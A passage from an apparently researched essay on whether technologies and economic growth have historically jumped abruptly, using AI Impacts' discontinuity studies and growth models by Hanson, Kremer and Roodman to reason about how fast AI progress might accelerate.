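where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 kilometres, which requires a launch speed of about 5 kilometres per second. At the best launch angle, 45 degrees, the missile moves forward at about 7,000 knots. A missile slow enough to be less than a hundred years ahead of the trend would have fallen into the sea within 300 kilometres.

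The first ballistic missile to cross the ocean therefore had to be extremely fast, but that alone did not make a jump inevitable. Grace pointed out that there would have been no jump if planes had been improving as quickly as rockets. Because rockets were improving faster, someone following both trends could have forecast the jump. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*, US Air Force leaders saw the potential of intercontinental missiles in the 1940s but expected them to supplement bombers rather than replace them.

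Of the causes of past jumps, a threshold is the easiest to imagine in AI research. If AI gets steadily faster at most steps in a research project but a person still has to do one slow step, the whole project speeds up only a little. Once AI learns to do that step too, the gains from years of progress on the other steps take effect all at once. The software teams that Narayanan describes, which write nearly all their code with AI but ship software only moderately faster, might be where aviation was in 1914. Narayanan would disagree, because he thinks the work left to people is hard to hand over at all.

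There is an important difference, however. A plane that runs out of fuel halfway across the Atlantic adds nothing to the record, but an AI system that can do half of a research project already saves some time. So part of the gain should arrive early, which would make the final jump smaller. A very large jump would require the last human step to be slow, hard to work around, and then suddenly unnecessary. (Tests that give no credit for partly correct answers can also produce jumps in AI scores, for much the same reason as the Atlantic record.)

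### A new medium

Until 1858, a message could cross the Atlantic only as fast as a ship. The journey took twelve days by ship and land, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2017). Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours on the new cable, and President James Buchanan's reply took ten hours.

Samuel Morse had sent the first telegram fourteen years earlier, but a working cable across an ocean was new, so this jump too came partly from crossing a threshold. In *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, AI Impacts says it had expected jumps to be more likely in transatlantic message speed than in message speed generally, because the narrower measure excludes technologies that work only on land or over short distances.

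The cable's signals were also so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). One engineer tried to fix this by raising the voltage, which ruined the insulation, and the cable failed after about six weeks. Even while it worked, a ship was quicker for long messages. Grace puts the limit at about 1,400 words, assuming the speed of the Queen's message, about 6 words an hour. Buchanan's 149-word reply went at about 15 words an hour, which would raise the limit to about 3,400 words.

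It took eight years to lay a second working cable, mostly because of a lack of support. The American businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to connect the continents, put in a lot of his own money and kept founding new companies. Grace thought Field might have brought the telegraph forward by years, but without changing the size of either jump much.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* examined the information a link can carry per second, multiplied by the distance it carries it. By contrast with measures that ignore capacity, this one had no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. The cable delivered the first few words much sooner, but its capacity was low.

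Something similar could happen with AI. An AI system can finish many short tasks far faster than a person can, so the time needed for one short task might show an enormous jump while research as a whole hardly changed. To cause a jump in research overall, AI would have to be good at long, connected projects from the start or become good at them very quickly, whereas telegraph capacity grew gradually.

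Copying might be a better candidate for a new medium. A human researcher takes decades to train, but a company can run many copies of a trained model as soon as it has the computers. So if a model became good enough to do a researcher's job, the number of researchers could jump, even if that model were only slightly better than the one before. The company would need enough spare computing power to run the copies, and enough useful work for them that did not have to wait for slow experiments.

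### Unusual willingness to pay

The Pyramid of Djoser seems to have depended more on a ruler who wanted a colossal stone monument and could command the labour to build it than on a new physical effect. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the pyramid about 9,000 years ahead of the trend. After the burst of pyramid-building that followed, the height record stood until Lincoln Cathedral broke it in 1311. The first structure to beat the tallest pyramid by more than a fifth was the 300-metre Eiffel Tower, in 1889.

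After such a long pause, the next advance also looked like a jump. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built. It was only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at each date, because that trend includes several church spires that took the record after taller ones were damaged.

The Paris Gun, a German weapon, shelled Paris from about 120 kilometres away in 1918. Its shells rose to 42.3 kilometres, 227 years ahead of the trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018). AI Impacts may have missed some earlier guns, but thought these were unlikely to remove the jump altogether.

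The Paris Gun was a poor weapon. Each shell carried only 7 kilograms of explosive, and the barrel needed replacing after 65 shots, according to *Paris Gun begins bombardment of Paris*. It was accurate enough to hit a city but not anything smaller. The aim was to frighten Parisians, which may explain why Germany accepted these drawbacks. Grace suggested that other countries could perhaps have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. The Treaty of Versailles banned the gun, so the German army turned to rockets. The gun's altitude record stood for 24 years, until a V-2 rocket reached 85 kilometres in 1942, a height that was itself 120 years ahead of the trend.

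The George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931, had more practical value. Cars and growing suburbs had created strong public demand for new roads and bridges, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC*. The main span was 3,501 feet long, almost double the previous record, and 132 years ahead of the trend in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*. The trend is too irregular for the exact number of years to mean much, but the bridge was a discontinuity under every alternative trend line the researchers tried.

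Both money and design contributed to this jump. The chief engineer, Othmar Ammann, used a more flexible design that saved nearly $10 million, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' profile *George Washington Bridge*. Other engineers could build on the same approach. The Golden Gate Bridge broke the record by 20% when it opened six years later, and Japan's Akashi Kaikyō Bridge reached 6,532 feet in 1998.

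A government or company could try to produce a jump in AI by spending far more on training one model than anyone had before. That would work only if a much better model was already feasible and nobody had been willing to pay for it. Such an opportunity is less likely in AI than it was in ancient Egypt, where probably few people were competing to build the tallest structure. Several rich companies are competing to have the best AI model, and each has a reason to spend more as soon as doing so is profitable. An emergency government programme might be an exception. But progress that depends only on extra spending can stop when the spending stops, unless the new model helps to pay for the next one or to design it.

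### Does heavy investment prevent jumps?

AI Impacts found weak support in Atlantic crossing speed records for the argument that hard work on a problem uses up the easy gains and so makes large jumps rare. Passenger liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest ship in regular service, and their records improved often and in small steps. Once planes took over, people seem to have cared less about the Atlantic record, and it improved in bigger steps. In 1979 an airliner dating from 1965 set the record for crossings below the speed of sound, so somebody could probably have set it years earlier. But planes differ from ships in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of effort.

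The Manhattan Project produced one of the largest jumps on record, and it cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, or roughly 1% of the United States' 1943 GDP spread over a few years. The investment argument requires that people have already spent decades collecting the easy gains. Nobody had done that for nuclear weapons, which most physicists had considered plausible only since about 1939, so the project is not a clear counterexample to the argument.

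Grace thought most of the money probably went toward finishing sooner. About half of it paid for enriching uranium by several methods at once, and other countries' later programmes were much cheaper. A slower, cheaper project would probably have made the same jump later. The minimum size of a bomb may also explain some of the spending, since nobody could pay slightly more for a slightly better explosive.

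The investment argument fits superconductors and missiles less well. Physicists had worked on superconductors for 75 years before the record jumped, and in the 1950s the superpowers had strong reasons to want faster ways to deliver weapons. In both cases, years of effort had produced steady gains with a familiar technology, metal alloys or aircraft, and the jump came from a different one. Heavy investment can use up the easy gains from known methods without showing how much an unfamiliar method would add.

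So the large sums going into AI are a good reason to doubt that anyone will cause a jump just by outspending everyone else. They are a weaker reason to doubt a jump from a new method or from crossing a threshold, and could even make one more abrupt. The Manhattan Project spent years building factories before it could build a bomb. An AI company that discovered a much better algorithm would already have its data centres, so it could start using the algorithm at full scale almost immediately.

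## Why did many famous inventions leave no jump?

Penicillin, Eli Whitney's cotton gin and the printing press are often described as sudden breakthroughs. AI Impacts looked for a jump in each case, and found either none or one too uncertain to count as robust. Sometimes the invention replaced something that was already improving quickly, or years passed before many people could use it. Poor records are also part of the explanation, since the surviving figures are often for something the invention affected only indirectly.

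### Penicillin, the cotton gin and printing

Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, suggested that a jump from penicillin could have been a leap in effectiveness, a dramatic fall in cost, a rise in life expectancy or a drop in how common a disease was. AI Impacts looked at syphilis, one of the drug's main uses.

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in reducing American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015. The sharpest fall, worth five years, came around 1940, too early for penicillin to have caused it. Doctors first gave the drug to a patient in 1941, and in June 1942 the United States had only enough to treat ten people. A national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938 may explain some of the early fall, but the researchers found the timing strange and thought they might be missing something.

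Penicillin replaced a treatment that already worked for patients who could tolerate it. Courses of arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of the patients who finished them, while an early success rate for penicillin was 85%. But the old course took about a year and was toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients got enough of it to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish. If these figures are comparable, penicillin raised the share of all patients cured from roughly 23% to roughly 85%, an improvement that would not appear in cure rates for only those who finished treatment.

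Penicillin was an enormous improvement in the treatment of syphilis, but it might not be a large discontinuity, because treatment had already improved so much over the previous few decades. Until 1910 the usual treatment was mercury, which killed many patients and may not have helped the others. Doctors then began using Salvarsan, an arsenic drug that people called the "magic bullet".

Syphilis also usually takes years or decades to kill, so deaths are slow to reflect a cure. Penicillin may have caused a clearer jump in survival from infections that kill within days, such as blood poisoning, but AI Impacts didn't test that.

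The cotton gin has a similar reputation. According to *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, very few historians have seriously studied the machine itself, and most only note its role in starting the cotton boom. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that in 1793 the gin put the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend. If the data are right, that is a real jump, but the data are mostly second- or third-hand claims.

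Whitney's cotton gin was a fairly small jump because gins seem to have been improving by about 4% a year since 1747, when a foot-powered gin appears in the data. Before that the rate was about 0.05% a year, and at that pace Whitney's improvement would have taken more than a thousand years. Two earlier, much less famous gins look like thousand-year jumps, though missing records could easily explain both.

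Whitney's 1793 cotton gin pulled the fibre off the seed with wire teeth, whereas older gins pinched it off between rollers. The teeth damaged the fibre, but they could clean short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, yet some growers were still using foot-powered roller gins in the 1860s. American cotton production had been growing quickly before 1793 and stayed on about the same path afterwards.

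AI Impacts treated this steady growth as some evidence against a large jump in the gin's value for money. It is weaker evidence about whether the gin mattered, because cotton production might have levelled off without it. A graph of actual production cannot rule out that the gin's main effect was to keep an existing trend going.

The clearest change with printing was that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Over three centuries, the old rate would multiply production by about 7 and the new rate by about 126. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, the figures for 1500 were 180 years ahead of the old trend. But the figures for 900 had been 161 years ahead, without any invention comparable to the printing press.

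These numbers are poor evidence on whether printing itself improved abruptly, because book production in the Middle Ages depended heavily on how many monasteries, universities and towns there were. AI Impacts would rather have measured something like the pages one worker could produce in an hour, but had no early data. By one estimate, the press cut the labour cost of a book by a factor of about 340. By another, productivity rose only twentyfold over the first two centuries. If the first estimate is anywhere near right, workshop productivity jumped hugely, but the surviving production figures are too coarse to show it.

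### Crude first versions and improving rivals

A new technology often starts out worse than the old one. Suppose the best existing machine scores 100 and improves by 2% a year, and a new kind of machine starts at 50 and improves by 10% a year. For nine years the new machine is behind, so it has no effect on the record. Then it moves slightly ahead, and the record starts rising by 10% a year. Progress is now five times as fast, but the level never jumped. (The first transatlantic plane did cause a jump because planes couldn't enter that contest until they were already far faster than ships.)

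The steam engine developed more like the first case. Thomas Newcomen's engine began pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water, which condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, so the outside air pushed the piston down. The water also cooled the cylinder, so the next stroke wasted a lot of steam reheating it. Only about 0.5% of the energy in the coal became useful work. Coal mine owners could tolerate this waste because they had plenty of cheap coal, but few other businesses could.

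James Watt's main improvement was to condense the steam in a separate vessel, which let the cylinder stay hot. By then the old design had got much better. The engineer John Smeaton had carefully adjusted the proportions of Newcomen's engine, and by the usual estimates the efficiency of the best pumping engines changed like this:

| Date | Engine | Coal energy turned into useful work |
|---|---|---|
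| 1718 | Newcomen | 0.5% |
| 1767 | Newcomen type, measured by Smeaton | 0.8% |
| 1774 | Newcomen type, improved by Smeaton | 1.4% |
| Mid-1770s | Watt | 2.7% |
| 1834 | Best Cornish engines | 17% |

From 1718 to 1774, the efficiency of steam engines doubled about every 38 years. Watt then almost doubled it again within a year or two, which put his engine roughly 35 years ahead of that trend. But from 1767 to 1774, work on the old design had been raising efficiency at a rate that would double it about every nine years, and Watt's engine was only six or seven years ahead of that faster trend.

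Watt's first steam engines nearly doubled the efficiency of Smeaton's, but over the next sixty years refinements by many engineers raised it another sixfold, mostly through higher steam pressures and better use of the steam's expansion.

Steam also had to compete with water power, which kept improving. Smeaton's experiments in the 1750s had shown that a waterwheel fed from above gets about twice as much work out of a stream as one pushed from below. According to figures in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, water still supplied more than three times as much power as steam in Britain in 1800, and steam caught up only around 1830. Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before then, and that its contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after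 Watt's patent.

### Missing parts and slow adoption

Watt was delayed partly because he had to wait for someone else's invention. He patented the separate condenser in 1769, but his engine needed a large, accurately round cylinder, which nobody could make reliably until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a better boring machine in the mid-1770s. Even then the engine could only pump, and Watt needed more inventions in the 1780s before it could turn mill machinery.

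Some inventions need several pieces of knowledge to come together. Mokyr's *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (2016) gives the example of the bicycle, which needed both air-filled tyres and a working chain to be practical. If the pieces arrive one at a time, each may improve the product a little, and progress is smooth. But if the product is nearly useless without the last piece, people may see a sudden change when that piece arrives.

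Photography is closer to this second pattern. With dry plates, photographers no longer had to coat a glass plate with wet chemicals just before taking each picture. According to *Developing technologies* (Utterback, 1995), dry plates did little to widen the market, so George Eastman set out to build a whole system. His Kodak camera of 1888 came loaded with film, and customers sent the camera back to the company, which developed the pictures and reloaded it.

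The best-known study of slow adoption is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity took so long to make American factories more productive. Thomas Edison's company opened its first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920.

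A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

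Factory owners often needed a new building to get those gains, and their old ones still worked. Many waited until their existing plant wore out or their business grew. Electricity from power stations also got cheaper, particularly after about 1914. Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David linked roughly half of this increase to the spread of small motors. So the effect on productivity was fairly sudden, but it came about forty years after the first power stations.

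Slow adoption can hide even a very large improvement from national statistics. Between 1899 and 1920, electric motors' share of factory power rose by about two percentage points a year. If every factory had doubled its output as soon as it switched, and shares of power roughly matched shares of output, this would still have added only about 2% a year to total manufacturing output.

Competition does not always speed up adoption. Macher, Miller and Osborne (2017), in *Finding Mr. Schumpeter*, studied when cement plants adopted a fuel-saving kiln between 1953 and 2013. Plants were more likely to adopt it where it would save a lot on fuel, but less likely where they had many competitors nearby. In their model, this is because a firm with many competitors may not sell enough cement to earn back the cost of the kiln.

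### Do historians think technology leaps?

Historians and economists have argued for decades about whether technology changes gradually or in leaps. In *Science, Technology, and Knowledge*, Mokyr (1998) compares this to the dispute in biology between those who think species change gradually and those, like Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who think evolution can move in bursts.

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), Mokyr distinguished macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, which are small steps that make an existing technique cheaper, more reliable or easier to use. He argued that both occur and that each needs the other. Microinventions are far more common and account for most gains in productivity, but Mokyr argued that they eventually run into diminishing returns unless a macroinvention gives people something new to improve. A macroinvention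 need not perform well or make much money at first, because Mokyr defined it by the novelty of the idea.

In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla argued that every new object is based on one that already existed. His examples include the cotton gin, which he traced back to an Indian roller gin, and early electric motors, some of which copied the rocking beam of a steam engine. Basalla thought people believe in sudden inventions partly because the earlier versions have been lost or hidden, partly because people like heroic inventors, and partly because they mistake a large economic change for a large technical one.

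The cotton gin supports Basalla on all of this, since the obscure gins before Whitney's may have been bigger advances than his. But Basalla's evidence is about where designs come from, and it doesn't show how fast performance rises. An invention that comes from a long line of earlier designs can still perform far better than any of them. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used ordinary explosives to squeeze its plutonium, yet it was thousands of times as powerful as any chemical bomb of the same weight.

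Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson measured performance directly in *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986). They followed three American industries from their beginnings to 1980, with one main measure for each:

- for cement, how many barrels a day the largest kiln could produce
- for airlines, how many seat-miles a year the most capable plane could fly
- for minicomputers, the speed of the central processor.

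They compared each year's best machine with the previous year's best. In all three industries they found long periods of small improvements with occasional large breaks, such as the rotary kiln, the jet airliner and the integrated circuit. New firms usually introduced the breaks that made existing firms' skills obsolete, while established firms usually introduced those that built on existing skills.

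This is good evidence that progress in these industries was uneven, but it doesn't show how many of the breaks meet AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity, which depends on how fast each measure had been improving before. The size of the largest kiln is also a product feature, and AI Impacts found the most jumps in metrics of that kind. The cost of a ton of cement might have fallen more smoothly.

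In a 1990 follow-up on cement, glass and minicomputers, Anderson and Tushman found that most technical progress came after a break, while rival designs were competing to become the standard. The design that made the break never became the standard. This fits the history of steam, in which the first version mattered mostly because people could improve it.

Daniel Levinthal, who studies business strategy, tries to reconcile the two sides in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998). He argues that the critical event is often the use of an existing technology in a new market, with little change to the technology itself. He calls this "speciation", a term from biology. Customers in the new market want different things and may have more money to spend, so the technology develops quickly in a new direction. It may eventually replace older products in other markets.

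His main case is wireless communication. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz built equipment to produce and detect radio waves in a laboratory. Within a decade Guglielmo Marconi was adapting similar equipment to send telegraph messages to places without wires, such as ships. Ships needed range, which had hardly mattered to Hertz, so engineers had reason to develop stronger transmitters and better receivers. Commercial broadcasting began around 1920 with technology developed for point-to-point messages. By 1930 about 40% of American households owned a radio.

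### Abrupt inventions, abrupt performance and abrupt effects

Much of this dispute comes from using the word "abrupt" for three different things. An invention is abrupt if its central idea has no close predecessor. A rise in performance is abrupt if it puts some metric far ahead of its past trend, which is what AI Impacts measured. An effect on society is abrupt if the way people live, work or fight changes quickly. Any of these can happen without the other two.

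Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin in 1928 was very abrupt, since it began when mould contaminated a dish of bacteria. But doctors didn't treat a patient with the purified drug until thirteen years later, and AI Impacts found no jump in syphilis deaths or in cure rates among patients who finished treatment.

The *Great Eastern* was an abrupt advance, at least in size, but it was mostly a much larger version of ships people already knew how to build. It also had little effect on shipping. As Grace notes, nobody ever filled its cargo holds, and it lost money for years until its owners sold it in 1864 to a company that used it to lay cables.

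Radio broadcasting changed home life within about ten years, without a new physical principle or a sudden improvement in the equipment. Enough listeners had cheap receivers, and companies discovered a market for entertaining them.

The same distinctions apply to AI. A new training method could be a radical idea and still do no better than existing methods at first. Models' test scores could rise steadily for years before the models suddenly affected some profession, because they had become just reliable enough for an employer to use one on its own. A sudden change in the job market would therefore not prove that the scores had jumped.

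Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI's effects on the wider economy to be gradual, but a weaker reason to expect a gradual intelligence explosion. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories before electric motors did them much good, and motor makers had to wait for them to do it. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Slow sales could still hold the company back by leaving it less money for computers and experiments.

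## Has economic growth ever sped up abruptly?

The world economy combines many thousands of technologies, so in most periods it grows more smoothly than any single one of them. But its growth has sped up greatly. It now doubles in a couple of decades, whereas for most of human existence a doubling took hundreds of thousands of years. The usual account places nearly all of that speedup in two episodes, the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Both raised the growth rate rather than causing a sudden jump in output. People still disagree about whether they were separate breaks or parts of one long acceleration.

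### The farming and industrial transitions

Economists measure the size of the world economy as gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Nobody recorded it for most of history, but most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so researchers can estimate it for earlier years by multiplying the estimated population by a subsistence income.

The economist Robin Hanson summarized the history of growth in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). Over roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling about every 250,000 years. Some people began to farm about 10,000 years ago, and the farming population then doubled about every 900 years. Within the last few centuries, the doubling time of world output fell to about 15 years.

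| Transition | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Time the change took | Share of the earlier doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 250,000 years | 900 years | A few thousand years | 1–2% |
| Industry | 900 years | 15 years | A few hundred years | About a quarter to a third |

The industrial transition was much faster than the transition to farming in calendar time, but farming was far more sudden relative to the pace of the economy before it. Even so, nobody alive during the transition to farming could have noticed it.

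The world population estimates in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) show how growth can speed up without a jump in level. They are 4 million in 10,000 BC, 5 million in 5000 BC, 7 million in 4000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC. Population at most doubled from one date to the next, but the growth rate in the last period was about fifteen times the rate in the first.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied a stricter test, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed for judging a future AI takeoff. Growth counts as abrupt if the economy doubles within some period before it has ever doubled within a period four times as long. For example, a one-year doubling would be abrupt if no four-year doubling came before it. On the standard estimates, this has happened only in the early farming era, between 4000 and 3000 BC and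 probably also between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because each faster doubling followed one that took at most four times as long.

### Britain industrialised gradually

Even in Britain, where industrialisation began, growth rose less sharply than historians once thought. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output grew by about 3% a year between 1801 and 1831. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later cut that to about 2%. Cotton and iron had grown very fast, but Deane and Cole had given them too much weight. The two industries were a small part of the economy, and most people still worked in trades that had changed little.

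Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later extended the record back to 1270. They found that output per person grew by 0.20% a year in England between 1270 and 1700, with much of the growth coming in bursts after the Black Death and in the late seventeenth century. In Britain between 1700 and 1870, it grew by 0.48% a year, broadly in line with Crafts and Harley. Growth clearly accelerated, but people living through it might not have called it an explosion, since income per person would still take about 145 years to double at the later rate, compared with about 350 years at the earlier one.

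The rest of the world took longer still. According to *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018), world income per person fluctuated between about $450 and $700 (in 1990 prices) before the Industrial Revolution. By 1870, about a century after James Watt patented his improved steam engine, it had reached only about $870. By 2008 it was over $7,600.

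### Growth as a series of phases

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models economic growth since two million BC as a few phases, each with its own constant growth rate. The simplest version adds four exponentials. A small, fast-growing part of the economy makes almost no difference to the total at first, but eventually it outgrows everything else and determines the overall growth rate.

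The other version, which Hanson preferred, needs only three exponentials, because it also adjusts how sharply one phase replaces another:

total = (oldᵃ + newᵃ)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson suggests that the switch to farming was sharp because farming competed with hunting for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied better farming technology.

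| Phase | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed phase from about 1730 | 58 years | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson guessed at a future phase by assuming it would speed up growth by as much as an earlier one had. In the preferred version, farming grew about 245 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those numbers gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The simple sum gives a much wider range, from about three weeks to four years, because it includes the slower step through the unnamed phase.

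The date is even less certain. If the industrial phase lasts for as many doublings of output as earlier phases did, the preferred version implies that the next phase should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings differently moves the date to 2067 or 2075.

Hanson's method did fairly well on one check. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only a 22-fold rise. It also puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when growth should have been about 5.5% a year, the average of the farming and industrial rates. Actual growth has been closer to 3%.

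In *Flexible Law Wins*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that each past transition took less than a quarter of the previous doubling time, and infers that the next would take about five years. This assumes that everything in an economy speeds up together, but some delays hardly change. Raising a child took about as long in 1900 as in 1700, and a new phase that still depended on people growing up and learning a trade could not arrive in five years. Hanson's proposed cause, machines that replace most human mental work, would remove that particular delay.

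Someone who knew where to look might see a new growth phase coming. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. The economy reached roughly the same growth rate only much later, in the industrial era. This is only a rough coincidence, and such a sign is much easier to find afterwards than at the time.

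### Growth as one accelerating process

Michael Kremer explained growth without dividing it into separate phases. A larger population has more potential inventors, and each invention is worth more because any number of people can use an idea at once. Kremer therefore assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises until incomes fall back to subsistence. If land accounts for a third of the value of production, technology that is 1% better can support about 3% more people. Together, these assumptions imply that doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate.

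Kremer checked this against societies that had been cut off from each other since the end of the last ice age. Among the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, the larger regions started with more people and had faster technological progress and population growth. This supports the mechanism without relying on ancient growth rates, but there are only four or five cases, and the regions differed in many ways besides size.

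Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the same idea to world output. Without the random shocks and depreciation that he also included, the equation is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is output, and dY/dt is how much it rises per year. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aYᵇ. If b is zero, the growth rate is just a, whatever the size of the economy, and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2ᵇ, so the next doubling takes less time by the same factor. An endless series of shrinking intervals can add up to a finite total, and here it does:

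years until infinity = 1 ÷ (b × current growth rate)

Take an economy that is growing by 3% a year today. The table shows how long each doubling takes for three values of b.

| | b = 0 | b = 0.55 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 23.1 years | 19.2 years | 16.7 years |
| Second | 23.1 years | 13.1 years | 8.3 years |
| Third | 23.1 years | 9.0 years | 4.2 years |
| Fourth | 23.1 years | 6.1 years | 2.1 years |
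| All the doublings, however many | No limit | 61 years | 33 years |

Kremer's population data gave a b close to 1, while Roodman estimated 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC. In Roodman's model, random shocks greatly affect when growth takes off. When he simulated history repeatedly from 10,000 BC, one simulated economy took off before 3000 BC and others had not done so by AD 5000. In simulations starting from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047.

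Roodman did not expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread and natural resources are limited. When he simulated an economy that uses up its resources, output took off and then collapsed. He took this as a sign that growth is unstable over the long run, and he considered AI the most plausible cause of another surge.

The 2047 date also looks too early, even if growth follows the formula above. For output to reach infinity 28 years after 2019, it would already have to be growing about 6.5% a year. The model calculates growth from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate, and its median prediction for 2020 was 7%. Starting from the actual rate of about 3% gives a date around 2080.

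Roodman also tested whether the Industrial Revolution was a random deviation from the longer trend. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, he reports that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He then refitted the model to include the earlier growth before testing 1870, and did the same for 1913. Output was above the 90th percentile both times. Three such results in a row are unlikely to be chance, so the nineteenth century looks like a break even on a model of smooth acceleration.

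### Are the records good enough to decide?

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) concludes that the early data are mostly too unreliable to support either reading. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. AI Impacts' finding that early farming was abrupt depends on much the same figures. The better-grounded datasets, some of them archaeological, were if anything slightly at odds with steady acceleration. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a one-off transition would fit at least as well.

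In Kremer's own table, whether population growth sped up after AD 1 depends on the starting date. Growth slowed slightly, from about 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and AD 1 to about 0.06% a year between AD 1 and 1500. But if the earlier period starts in 10,000 BC instead, its average rate falls to about 0.04% a year, and growth speeds up after AD 1.

Christiano, who disagreed with much of Garfinkel's argument, accepted that these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the population estimate for AD 1 were off by that much, growth over the next fifteen centuries could have been anywhere from 0.03% to 0.09% a year.

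Garfinkel also fitted the accelerating equation to population data only up to 1700. The estimate of b ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth, so the pre-industrial data could not rule it out. This is the best evidence that the case for a long acceleration depends on data from the industrial era.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above zero. Any positive value still leads to infinity, and most of Garfinkel's range is positive. He also argued that one cannot say which curve fits noisy data better without a precise model of the noise. But he found it quite plausible that growth had sped up in episodes, and he particularly liked the archaeological evidence that farming had brought separate accelerations in different regions.

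Christiano defended the single process as the simpler theory. He argued that a three-phase model has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong, yet it fits the record since 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that hunting, farming and industrial societies differ so much that one equation for all of them would be surprising. Farmers could accumulate animals, tools and cleared land in a way that nomadic people could not, and modern economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Garfinkel still considered the single-process and three-phase theories about equally plausible.

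The choice between Hanson's phases and Roodman's curve matters less for the future than one might expect. Holden Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that if the world has already changed phase twice, it could do so again, and that Hanson's next phase would be about as dramatic as Roodman's curve. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes the more modest view that growth has sped up a great deal over history, nobody has a trustworthy account of why, and so nobody should be sure that it won't speed up again. Garfinkel's critique does weaken the argument that another acceleration is due, because if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, there is no trend that implies one.

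### A sudden takeoff with no special cause

Koppl and colleagues argue that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause, such as the ones historians have found in Britain's political institutions, Calvinism or a new respect for commerce. In their model, people make new goods by modifying one existing good or combining up to four, as when somebody put an internal combustion engine on a glider. Each attempt has a small chance of producing something worth keeping. The chance is lower when more goods are combined, but it doesn't change over time.

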